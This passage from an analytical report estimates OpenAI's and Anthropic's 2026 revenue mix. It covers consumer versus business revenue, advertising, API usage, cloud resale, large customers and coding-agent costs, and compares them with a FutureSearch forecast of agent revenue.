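
Business revenue more than tripled in the first nine months of 2026. Consumer revenue grew by roughly 60 to 85 percent, which would be fast at almost any other company. This range depends on executives' rounded growth rates, but only a large error in them would change the general picture.

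Reports differ on how much of the summer's growth came from consumers. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) relays CNBC's report on the shareholder meeting and says consumer revenue rose 20 percent in July and business revenue 32 percent. 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%* relays a later CNBC report on Friar's appearance at a Goldman Sachs conference and gives the 20 percent as growth in the company's total revenue. The second version is more likely, since FutureSearch cites a Bloomberg report that also puts total growth in July at just over 20 percent. If that version is right, consumer revenue grew by 8 to 10 percent that month.

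FutureSearch (2026) forecasts consumer revenue growth of 20 percent over the whole quarter, which is hard to reconcile with Brockman's figures. If total revenue grew 70 percent and business revenue doubled, 20 percent consumer growth would mean that business already made up 62 percent of revenue in June, before it reportedly overtook consumer revenue. Consumer growth of 40 to 45 percent fits the other figures better.

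Hu and Singh's source also claimed that OpenAI earned more from consumers in the third quarter than in all of 2025, which does not fit the other figures. In late 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, described revenue as "well more" than $13 billion, and at least 60 percent of that, or nearly $8 billion, would have come from consumers. Consumers can have supplied only about half of the $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter. The claim does fit business revenue, so someone may have confused the two.

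Business revenue also appears to overtake consumer revenue later when measured by booked revenue. OpenAI booked $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, according to The Information's figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). Applying each quarter's approximate mix gives a business share of 46 to 49 percent for the nine months, so consumers had probably still paid slightly more.

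The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI's revenue run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook. According to the report, consumers and businesses had both increased their spending less than OpenAI expected. Reuters said in *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* that it could not immediately verify this. The quarter in which business revenue doubled may have been an exception, helped by new models and price cuts, and OpenAI may not be able to keep up that pace.

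### Advertising and cheaper plans

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its advertising run rate passed $100 million within six weeks and reached $1 billion at the end of August, according to FutureSearch. By early December it was $3 billion, OpenAI told the Journal, or about 6 percent of the company's total. FutureSearch had expected $1.8 billion by December and had given only a 9 percent chance to a run rate of $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

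OpenAI had promised investors more than this. In April it expected $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $11 billion in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). Those are full-year totals. A business whose annualized revenue grew from $100 million in March to $3 billion in December, passing $1 billion in August, would earn only about $1 billion in 2026. FutureSearch also notes that the price of showing an ad a thousand times had fallen from $60 to as little as $25, and that only about 2 percent of ChatGPT prompts involved something a person could buy.

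The executives' statements don't make clear whether ads count as consumer or business revenue, since advertisers are businesses but pay for consumers' attention. At $1 billion in late August, ads were too small to have caused the crossing. They could matter more in 2027, when a large advertising business would increase OpenAI's revenue without anyone buying more work from an agent.

OpenAI's paying customers have grown faster than its consumer revenue. It had just over 50 million subscribers in March. By the third quarter, ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relays the Journal's account of an investor presentation. Consumer revenue rose by roughly 40 to 60 percent over the same period. FutureSearch's November page still uses the March figure and describes consumer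 growth as stalling.

In March, each subscriber therefore brought in an average of up to $25 a month. By September, the average excluding ads was $16 to $19, less than the price of Plus. The most likely explanation is cheaper plans such as ChatGPT Go. The comparison is rough because the 100 million may include employees on business plans, and excluding them would raise the average. But if many of the new subscribers are on cheap plans, subscriber growth is weak evidence about demand for agents that do expensive work.

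### Coding inside a ChatGPT subscription

Paid ChatGPT plans include Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A programmer who subscribes to Plus and uses ChatGPT for recipes and Codex to repair a website pays one fee, which OpenAI records as consumer revenue. Because the fee is fixed, it doesn't show how much she uses Codex.

There is no obviously correct way to divide her fee. Suppose she asks 1,000 questions in a month at 500 tokens each and gives Codex one job that takes 4 million tokens. Coding is then 89 percent of her tokens but only one of her 1,001 requests. Revenue probably depends on which product keeps her from cancelling, and OpenAI's billing records don't show that.

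The reports above don't show how much subscription revenue pays for coding, but user numbers give a sense of the possible amount. Sacra puts OpenAI's coding and work products at 20 million weekly users in mid-August, up from 2 million for Codex alone in March. If all 20 million were individual subscribers paying $20 a month, the total would be $4.8 billion a year, just under 10 percent of the September run rate. If a tenth of them paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro instead, the total would be $9.1 billion, or 18 percent.

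Both figures are probably too high. Many of the 20 million must be employees on business plans, whose fees are already counted as business revenue, and the calculation attributes each subscriber's whole fee to agents, even if they mostly use chat. A few percent of OpenAI's revenue seems more plausible than 18 percent. Even that share would matter when comparing OpenAI with a forecast of agent revenue, and it would mean that some consumer revenue comes from agents.

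### The consumer line in the scenario's path

FutureSearch's 2025 path to $100 billion put consumer revenue at $14.5 billion in June 2027. OpenAI was already close to that in March 2026, more than a year earlier, when consumers supplied a little under 60 percent of its roughly $25 billion in revenue.

| Run rate, $ billion | Path, September 2026 (interpolated) | OpenAI, September 2026 | Path, June 2027 |
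|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 9.3 | 21–24 | 14.5 |
| Enterprise and agents | 21.4 | 26–29 | 80.0 |
| Total | 30.7 | 50 | 94.5 |
| Consumer share | 30% | 41–47% | 15% |

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch doubted that tens of millions of people would keep paying $20 a month for a chatbot. Far more people subscribe than he expected, though many may now pay less than $20. His argument that only agents could bring in revenue on this scale depended partly on the consumer business staying small.

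OpenAI no longer looks able to reach the 15 percent consumer share by mid-2027. Even if consumer revenue stopped growing, the company's total run rate would have to reach roughly $140 billion to $160 billion for consumers to account for only 15 percent of it. At FutureSearch's current median of $95 billion, they would still account for at least 22 percent.

The path was much closer on business growth. Its combined enterprise and agent revenue triples between December 2025 and September 2026, from about $7 billion to $21.4 billion. OpenAI's business revenue grew by a factor of 3.1 to 3.4 over the same nine months, from a slightly higher start. But in the path, agents supply most of the September amount, $12.5 billion, while OpenAI's business total also includes ordinary ChatGPT seats and API calls unrelated to agents. To match the path's 41 percent share of total revenue, agents would have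 to account for about 70 to 77 percent of what businesses pay OpenAI, or somewhat less if Codex use on consumer plans counts.

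## Usage-priced API access and resale through cloud platforms

OpenAI's business revenue total combines fixed-price ChatGPT seats with usage-priced API access. Anthropic's share-sale filing reports fixed fees and usage charges separately, so it shows much more clearly how large usage-priced sales have become.

### Consumption and subscriptions at Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Customers billed by usage paid about $3.8 billion of the 2025 total, and subscribers paid the other $789 million. For the first half of 2026, The Indian Express (2026) puts the usage-based share at around 80 percent. The 2026 dollar amounts below are calculated by applying that rounded share to total revenue.

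| Anthropic's revenue, $ billion | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 3.8 (83%) | about 13.0 (80%) |
| Subscriptions | 0.79 (17%) | about 3.3 (20%) |
| Total | 4.59 | 16.29 |

Subscriptions brought in about four times as much in those six months as in the whole of 2025, and consumption about 3.4 times as much. Subscriptions grew slightly faster for any reading of "around 80 percent" between 78 and 82. This is a little surprising if agents drove the growth, since an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot. It may be because Anthropic also includes Claude Code in fixed-fee plans, so a programmer who starts using agents can add to either subscription or consumption revenue.

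The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported that in late 2025 Anthropic was planning for revenue of about $15.2 billion in 2026 and up to $70 billion in 2028. Anthropic expected over 80 percent of the 2028 total to come from the API and related business products. The 2026 forecast was far too low, as Anthropic had already earned $33.24 billion by the end of September. The forecast of the revenue mix looks more accurate so far, although "related business products" may include employees' seats, which Anthropic counts as subscriptions.

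### Growth by quarter

Anthropic amended its filing on November 2 to add third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarter's revenue as $16.96 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion that the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) had taken from earlier press reports.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Growth on previous quarter |
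|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.37 | – |
| April–June 2025 | 0.79 | about 110% |
| July–September 2025 | 1.38 | 76% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.05 | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | 131% |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 47% |

The 2025 figures for every quarter except July–September are calculated from Anthropic's half-year and full-year totals and its annual growth in the second quarter of 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives as 1,368 percent.

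Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. One slow quarter is weak evidence of that, since growth also dropped to 48 percent at the end of 2025, just before the two fastest quarters in the table. But at that time each quarter's dollar increase in revenue was still slightly larger than the last, whereas in the third quarter of 2026 the increase fell to $5.4 billion, from $6.8 billion in the second.

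Comparing the quarter's revenue with Anthropic's run rate suggests a sharper slowdown. Third-quarter revenue annualizes to $67.8 billion, which roughly reflects the pace in mid-August, the middle of the quarter. The run rate at the end of September, based mostly on that month's use, was $71 billion, only 5 percent higher. Between the second and third quarters, revenue had grown by an average of nearly 14 percent a month. The comparison spans about one month, so it is only a hint. An October run rate would have helped, but Anthropic left that figure blank in the November 2 amendment, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

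Lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. Price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If customers had used Claude just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47.

A shortage of computing power may have mattered too. In the third quarter Anthropic used $5 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its long-term contracts. A company with plenty of spare capacity would be unlikely to do that, though Anthropic may have needed the computers to train new models rather than to serve customers.

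### How a cloud sale works

Suppose an insurance company already rents computers from Amazon and wants Claude to read its claim forms. It can buy Claude through its Amazon account. Anthropic sets the price, provides the service and has a contract with the insurer, but Amazon bills the insurer, takes a fee and passes the rest on to Anthropic.

Customers spent about $2.16 billion on Claude through Amazon and Google in 2025, or 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Reuters. Anthropic kept about $1.81 billion of that after the two companies' fees of roughly $351 million. If all of these customers paid by use, cloud resale supplied 57 percent of Anthropic's usage-based revenue, more than its direct API sales did.

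The cloud companies also control when much of the money arrives. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and its cloud partners were responsible for collecting 60 percent of that.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $41 million | $386 million | $4.59 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Share through cloud companies | 11% | 32% | 47% | 48% |
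| Sales through cloud companies | $5 million | $124 million | $2.16 billion | $7.8 billion |

The 2026 column includes Microsoft, which signed a deal with Anthropic in November 2025. Hindustan Times gives the 48 percent share for the first half of 2026, while ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) gives it for January to September. Both may be right, since the share has barely changed since 2025.

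The fees appear to have grown much faster than the sales. If the three cloud companies received the whole $2.7 billion increase in payments to channel partners in the first half of 2026, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of Claude sales, up from 16 cents in 2025. Their share could be well below that, since other partners may have received some of the money.

Resale may help explain why Anthropic grew so quickly despite slow corporate purchasing, which a critic of *AI 2027* expected to hold back revenue. For example, an insurer that approved Amazon as a supplier years ago can try Claude through Amazon without setting up payments to another company. In its filing, Anthropic similarly credits the cloud companies' sales networks and existing customers with speeding up its growth.

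### The largest customers

Press accounts give different figures for Anthropic's dependence on large customers, mostly because they cover different periods.

| Period | Customers | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Two largest | 24% (12% each) |
| January–March 2026 | Five largest | 36% |
| January–June 2026 | One customer | 11% |
| July–September 2026 | Five largest | 21% |
| January–September 2026 | Five largest | about 25% |

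The nine-month figure comes from *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). It is consistent with the quarterly shares because the five largest customers' share fell as total revenue rose, so the later, lower-share quarters count for more in the nine-month total. OnlyCFO reports that the customer with 11 percent in the first half of 2026 was not one of the two that had 12 percent each in 2025. Those two had each fallen below 10 percent.

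Anthropic's five largest customers paid it about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $3.6 billion in the third, and The Indian Express notes that each spent a record amount in the third. Their share of its revenue still fell, because revenue from everyone else more than quadrupled, from about $3 billion to $13.4 billion. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier.

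Anthropic has not named its largest customers. According to 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, The Information reported that two of them supplied about $1.2 billion when Anthropic's run rate was about $4 billion, and some investors guessed that these were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The guess is plausible because both products offer Claude to many programmers, but nobody has confirmed it. The customer with 11 percent in early 2026 is also unidentified.

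If the investors were right, and the same two companies were Anthropic's largest customers throughout 2025, those companies paid it about $1.1 billion that year. That would be 29 percent of Anthropic's consumption revenue, nearly all of it for coding, from businesses that resell the models inside their own products. Anthropic could lose sales without either company ending its contract, because Cursor and GitHub Copilot both let programmers choose models from other developers.

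The two largest customers of 2025 made up a smaller share of revenue in 2026, but this is weak evidence that programmers were leaving those customers' tools for Claude Code. Each customer could have spent $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly three times its spending in all of 2025, and still accounted for less than 10 percent of revenue.

### Why existing customers spend nine times as much

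Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent for September 2026. It divides spending in the third quarter of 2026 by spending in the third quarter of 2025 for all customers who spent at least $1 in the earlier quarter, counting those who have left as zero in the later one. The definition, which OnlyCFO reproduces, excludes Pro and Max subscribers because their fixed fees don't vary with use.

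Most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 probably came from API and business customers that were already buying a year before. This is a rough estimate based on the retention rate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion. If Pro and Max plans supplied 17 percent of it, the share of all subscriptions in that year's revenue, the remaining customers paid $1.15 billion. Multiplying that by the ninefold retention rate gives $10.3 billion, or 61 percent of revenue a year later.

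A group's retention can reach 900 percent even if its typical customer spends no more than before. If ten customers each spend $10, and a year later nine still spend $10 while the tenth spends $810, the group spends nine times as much. OnlyCFO makes the same point when it recommends using medians.

Seat sales alone could hardly produce this much growth. An employer that already has seats for all 1,000 of its employees has no reason to buy 8,000 more. With usage pricing, the same employees can run up a bill nine times as large by giving long tasks to agents. But many employers had probably only tried Claude on a small scale in 2025. If one of them extended a customer-service bot from one product to nine, its spending could grow just as fast without any move to agents.

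Some large customers have promised Anthropic a minimum amount over one or more years, but the rest are free to cut back.

### Revenue from prohibited use

Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, then restricts or blocks their access. It expects the share to fall as enforcement improves.

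OnlyCFO attributes most of this revenue to distillation, in which a company collects Claude's answers and uses them to train a competing model. This may be the newsletter's own interpretation, and the violations could include other things. To the extent it is correct, some customers were paying for training data and had little other use for the answers. A competitor might ask Claude to fix a million bugs without caring about any of the programs. Anthropic would record this as consumption revenue, and anyone sorting its API traffic by subject would probably classify it as coding.

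The sum is too small to change the revenue mix, but it matters to a forecast that uses revenue to measure how much useful work AI is doing. Anthropic could also lose this money by enforcing its rules, even if demand from other customers stayed the same.

### OpenAI's API and sales through Microsoft

OpenAI's API has grown quickly too. In January 2026, Sam Altman announced that it had added $1 billion of annual recurring revenue in a single month, about twice FutureSearch's estimate for the entire API business in June 2024. The increase equaled about 5 percent of OpenAI's total annual recurring revenue. The Decoder points out that this is not the API's share of the total, which Altman didn't give.

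If the API had kept adding $1 billion a month, its run rate would have risen by about $9 billion between January and September. That would be about a third of the $26 billion to $29 billion that businesses were paying OpenAI by then, not counting the API's 2025 revenue. This estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates from one strong month, and OpenAI cut some prices during the year.

Since April 2026, OpenAI's revenue has also excluded all sales of its models that Microsoft hosts. If a company moved an agent from OpenAI's API to Microsoft's service, OpenAI's API business would therefore look smaller, even though the company was still running the same agent.

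OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to Reuters. The cloud companies' fees were too small to explain a difference that large in 2025, but probably not in 2026. If Anthropic had counted only a fifth of its cloud sales, the share that OpenAI used to count of sales through Microsoft, its 2025 revenue would have been about $1.7 billion lower, which is closer to the amount OpenAI claims.

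### Was FutureSearch wrong about the API?

Anthropic earned about $13 billion from usage-based charges in the first half of 2026. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch had thought it very implausible that OpenAI's API revenue would reach $10 billion, because prices were falling and customers could easily switch providers. Those reasons applied to any developer.

He seems to have been wrong about prices so far. Anthropic lost $600 million to price cuts and discounts in the third quarter, a small amount compared with its $17 billion of revenue. Its spending on computing, which includes training new models, fell from 201 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later, so it was not selling tokens at cost. Customers also paid for the newest models when cheaper ones were available. Models released within the previous six months brought in over 80 percent of third-quarter revenue,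 according to OnlyCFO.

Anthropic's falling share of spending in OpenRouter's analysis suggests that Schwarz was closer to the truth about switching. Customers that readily upgrade to Anthropic's latest model may switch just as readily to a better one from OpenAI.

FutureSearch may still have been right that most of the money would come from agents. The API is a way of charging for a model, and customers can run agents on it, so an employer's payments for an agent's work can be counted as API revenue. The API's growth disproves only the expectation that selling tokens would remain a small business.

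The amount of use suggests that short chats can't account for most of the revenue. At a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, $13 billion buys 2.6 quadrillion tokens. Divided into 500-token answers, that would be about 29 billion answers a day for six months, or more than three a day for every person on Earth. Customers must be using Claude for much longer tasks, but those tasks needn't involve agents. For example, an insurer might have Claude copy the date and amount from each of 10 million claim forms, which would use a lot of tokens but need only one request and one reply per form.

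More of Anthropic's large customers now use its API as well as its own applications. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the past year used both Claude Platform, its service for developers building on the models, and at least one of its applications. The share was around 30 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). One employer can therefore pay for seats, Claude Code and API use by its own automated systems at the same time.

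Hindustan Times attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, but gives no amounts for either. Agents' share of revenue can't be inferred from the 80 percent consumption share, and could even exceed it, since people also run agents on fixed-fee plans. To match the 41 percent agent share interpolated from FutureSearch's path for September 2026, agents would have to supply about half of Anthropic's consumption revenue, or less if some of its subscription revenue came from agents.

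## Revenue from coding agents

An estimate of revenue from coding agents has to start from their running costs and the few revenue figures that companies and their investors have made public.

### One coding session

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, edit them and run commands. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic says in its IPO filing that Claude Code can plan, write, test and debug software (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

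Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent searches for the payment code, reads several files and writes a test that reproduces the fault. Then it edits the code and runs the test. If the test fails, the agent reads the error message, revises the code and tries again. The programmer may type only one sentence before checking the result.

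The model keeps no memory between steps, so at each step the software around it sends it the whole session so far, including the files and error messages. The model then writes only the next action. The customer therefore pays for the model to read the same text dozens of times.

For example, a session might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and take 50 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 written by the model and 1,500 from files and test results. The model reads 20,000 tokens at the first step and 118,000 at the last, for a total of 3.45 million over the session. The table uses illustrative prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The last column assumes caching, which gives a 90 percent discount on text the model has already processed.

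| | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text read | 118,000 | $0.59 | $0.59 |
| Text read again | 3,332,000 | $16.66 | $1.67 |
| Text written | 25,000 | $0.63 | $0.63 |
| Total | 3,475,000 | about $17.90 | about $2.90 |

At the same prices, a 500-token chat question with a 500-token answer costs 1.5 cents. The coding session costs about 190 times as much with caching and about 1,200 times as much without it.

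Cost also rises faster than the length of the session. Doubling the steps to 100 would increase the text read from 3.45 million tokens to 11.9 million, because each later step rereads a longer record. Coding tools limit this by summarising the older parts of long sessions, but an agent that works for a whole afternoon can still cost far more than several agents that each work for half an hour.

### What heavy users pay

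In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison estimated that in 30 days he used tokens worth $1,199.79 in Claude Code and $980.37 in Codex at API prices, on plans that cost him $100 each. He described himself as a moderately heavy user.

Anthropic would have earned twelve times as much from the same work if Willison had paid by the token. He also observed that enterprise customers were now paying API prices. When an employer moves its programmers from fixed fees to usage charges, coding revenue can rise severalfold without any more coding, so some of the growth in 2026 may reflect a change in billing. Usage charges may also lead employers to ask their programmers to use coding agents less.

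The filing offers a broader comparison, which press accounts describe in two ways. GeekPark's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) says that people on Claude Enterprise plans who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5 percent of those who did spent about 20 times as much. IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026) gives the same ratio but compares customers, which could mean whole companies. GeekPark's version must be right, since no large company's bill for Claude would average less than $75 a month. Rijo also reports the $75 as a per-user figure.

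The heaviest users therefore spent up to about $1,500 a month. The comparison is between the heaviest coders and average non-coders, so it does not show that a typical programmer with Claude Code spends 20 times as much as a colleague without it. If the other 95 percent of Claude Code users spent $75 a month, the average for all Claude Code users would be about $146, or about twice the non-coders' figure. If they spent $500, the average would be $550, or about seven times the non-coders' figure.

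At $1,500 a month, a heavy user's coding agent costs an employer $18,000 a year. FutureSearch's estimates of American salaries imply that the average software engineer earns about $138,000, so the agent adds roughly 13 percent to the cost of employing one. In early 2025, the reported prices for future agents were $2,000 a month for a simple agent and $10,000 a month for one that works as a software developer. Anthropic's heaviest enterprise users pay less than $2,000 a month, for a tool that a programmer still directs.

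### Reported run rates

Revenue figures for individual coding products are scarce, and none of those in the table comes from Anthropic's filing.

| Date | Product | Run rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cursor | about $50 million | Press report |
| June 2025 | Cursor | $500 million | Press report |
| July 2025 | Claude Code | over $200 million | Company statement |
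| October 2025 | Claude Code | nearly $1 billion | Unnamed source |
| December 2025 | Claude Code | over $1 billion | Company statement |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | over $2.5 billion | Analyst |

The Cursor figures and the July figure for Claude Code are from The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). The October figure is from a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). According to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*, Anthropic gave the December figure when it bought Bun, a maker of software for programmers. The February figure is from the analyst Morningstar interviewed. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, gives the same $2.5 billion, but the two figures may share an origin, so this may not be independent confirmation.

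Claude Code's run rate rose about fivefold between July and October 2025, changed little by early December and then more than doubled by February. According to the training company Enterprise DNA, Uber gave Claude Code to 5,000 engineers in December, and 84 percent of them were using it at least monthly by April. Enterprise DNA doesn't give a source for these figures, so the example only illustrates how quickly one employer's spending can grow.

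Customers were spending roughly $700 million a year on Cursor and Claude Code in mid-2025, based on the two products' combined run rate. Adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's total would count some of that money twice, because Anthropic's total already includes what Cursor pays for Claude.

The table has no rows for Codex or GitHub Copilot because OpenAI's executives have mainly discussed Codex's users and its effect on business sales, and Microsoft's accounts combine Copilot with other products. The last Claude Code figure is from February. Anthropic's total run rate has grown at least fourfold since then, and Claude Code's may have grown by more or less.

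### Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue

Claude Code alone gives the lower estimate. The next table divides its run rate by Anthropic's total at about the same date.

| Run rate, $ billion | Claude Code | Anthropic | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0.2 | 4 | 5% |
| October 2025 | 1.0 | 7 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1.0 | 9 | 11% |
| February 2026 | 2.5 | 15–19 | 13–17% |

The February total is an estimate. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* puts Anthropic's run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May. If the run rate grew by a constant percentage each month between those dates, it was about $15 billion in mid-February. Multiplying first-quarter revenue by four instead gives $19 billion.

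Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue rose quickly in its first months and then stayed between about 11 and 17 percent, because Anthropic's other revenue was growing nearly as fast. These shares may depend on how Anthropic divides a subscriber's fee between Claude Code and chat, and the reported run rates come without an explanation of that split.

The upper estimate adds revenue from coding by API customers and from companies whose coding tools run on Claude. Interpolating between run rates suggests that Claude Code brought in roughly $0.4 billion in 2025, or 9 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's two largest customers paid it about $1.1 billion that year. If they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, as some investors guessed, their payments would bring coding to a third of Anthropic's revenue.

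That leaves about $2.3 billion of usage charges from everyone else, assuming that most Claude Code revenue was also usage-priced. If half of this paid for coding, the total would be 58 percent. The calculation includes what Cursor pays Anthropic but not Cursor's own sales, so nothing is counted twice.

In 2026, about $80 of every $100 of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges and $20 from subscriptions. If Claude Code still brings in $15 of that $100, and customers pay for all of it by use, the other usage charges come to about $65.

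| Part of the other $65 that pays for coding | Coding's share of revenue |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| A quarter | 31% |
| Half | 48% |
| Three quarters | 64% |

The most important missing figure is coding's share of revenue. Anthropic has published studies that sort samples of Claude conversations and API requests by task, but the share can't be calculated directly from them. A coding session that costs several dollars and a question that costs a cent may each count once, and some customers may use more expensive models than others. If coding sessions are longer than average, coding's share of revenue will be higher than its share of traffic.

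There is some reason to think that coding's share is large. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes the current market to rapid growth in coding and to start-ups building products on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. It also found in conversations with large companies that most of their AI spending was in engineering and data science departments. Half is a reasonable middle assumption, but a quarter or three quarters would also fit this evidence.

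Claude Code's share of revenue has a modest effect on the middle estimate. If that share had doubled to 30 percent since February, the estimate would rise only from 48 to 55 percent, because a larger share for Claude Code would leave a smaller one for other usage charges. If subscribers supplied all of Claude Code's revenue instead, the estimate would also be 55 percent.

Some coding revenue does not come from agents. Programmers also paste error messages into chats and use tools that suggest the next line as they type. These uses are much cheaper than long agent sessions, so they probably bring in a small part of coding revenue. Still, the share of revenue from coding agents must be somewhat smaller than the share from all coding uses.

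FutureSearch's path to $100 billion implies that agents of all kinds should supply about 41 percent of the leading company's run rate in September 2026. Claude Code would fall far short at 15 percent. Anthropic could plausibly match the path with coding alone, but coding agents would have to account for another $26 billion of the $65 billion, or 40 percent.

Anthropic does better in dollars. On the path, agents bring in $12.5 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic's total run rate is $71 billion, so a 15 percent share from agents would already be $10.7 billion, and the middle estimate is $34 billion.

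### What can be said about OpenAI

The same calculation doesn't work for OpenAI because there is no Codex revenue figure to base a lower estimate on. The growth of OpenAI's business revenue gives a rough limit on how much coding agents could have added over the summer.

OpenAI's business run rate doubled in the third quarter to between $26 billion and $29 billion, an increase of roughly $13 billion to $15 billion. If coding agents accounted for the whole increase, they added 26 to 29 percent of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate in three months. Their actual contribution must have been smaller, since some of the new business revenue surely came from ordinary seats and other API use.

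Coding agents would have to bring in $20.5 billion to make up 41 percent of OpenAI's run rate. Even if the whole summer increase came from agents, OpenAI would need another $6 billion to $7 billion from agents that businesses were already using in June or that individuals use on ChatGPT plans. This is possible, but it requires generous assumptions at every step. Coding agents probably supply a smaller share of revenue at OpenAI than at Anthropic, mainly because OpenAI earns much more from consumers.

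### Why did Anthropic slow down?

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third. Monthly estimates made the slowdown look sharper. On October 15, before Anthropic published its results, Blodget (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that revenue had barely grown between July and September. *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* (赵, 2026) relays a calculation by the financial blog ZeroHedge that monthly growth had fallen from about 33 percent to between 3.4 and 6.6 percent.

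The filing later supported these estimates. The run rate rose from about $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September, roughly 4.5 percent a month. Although that growth is comparatively slow, the September run rate was more than double Anthropic's best case for 2026 as of October 2025, which was $26 billion according to Newsmax.

**Saturation.** Understanding AI raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products was running out. PitchBook had warned earlier that Anthropic's revenue base would narrow if enterprise coding plateaued. This could happen if most programmers who want an agent already have one, or if employers refuse to pay more per programmer.

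Employers were worried about the cost. Enterprise DNA says that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, a pace that would have tripled its planned spending for the year. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, head of the household-appliance company Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models existential. In a survey of nearly 400 companies cited by Inc. Russia (2026), one in four had postponed or cancelled AI projects.

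The timing weakens this evidence. The survey took place in April and May, and Axios published its article on June 2, both during Anthropic's fastest quarter. Companies may have taken a few months to act on their concerns, but Anthropic evidently grew very rapidly while they were complaining about spending.

SemiAnalysis argues that AI spending has plenty of room to grow because many technologically advanced large companies spend well under $2,000 a year on AI per employee. This is better evidence of room to grow in office work than in coding. If a tenth of a company's employees are engineers and they account for all its AI spending, $2,000 per employee is $20,000 per engineer, slightly more than Anthropic's heaviest enterprise users pay. The company-wide average can therefore be low even if the coding market is already fairly saturated.

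Coding revenue is also large enough that market saturation is a serious possibility. If coding supplied $34 billion of Anthropic's run rate in September, that equaled 15 percent of what American employers pay software engineers. Producing that much revenue would take 1.9 million people spending $18,000 a year, more than the 1.66 million software engineers FutureSearch counted in the United States. But Anthropic sells worldwide, and companies can run agents without a programmer at the keyboard, so these comparisons don't show that the market is near its limit.

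**Customers moving to OpenAI.** OpenAI's revenue growth sped up just as Anthropic's slowed. OpenAI's rose from 18 percent in the second quarter to about 50 percent in the third, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. Bloomberg attributes the recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

| Revenue, $ billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
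|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
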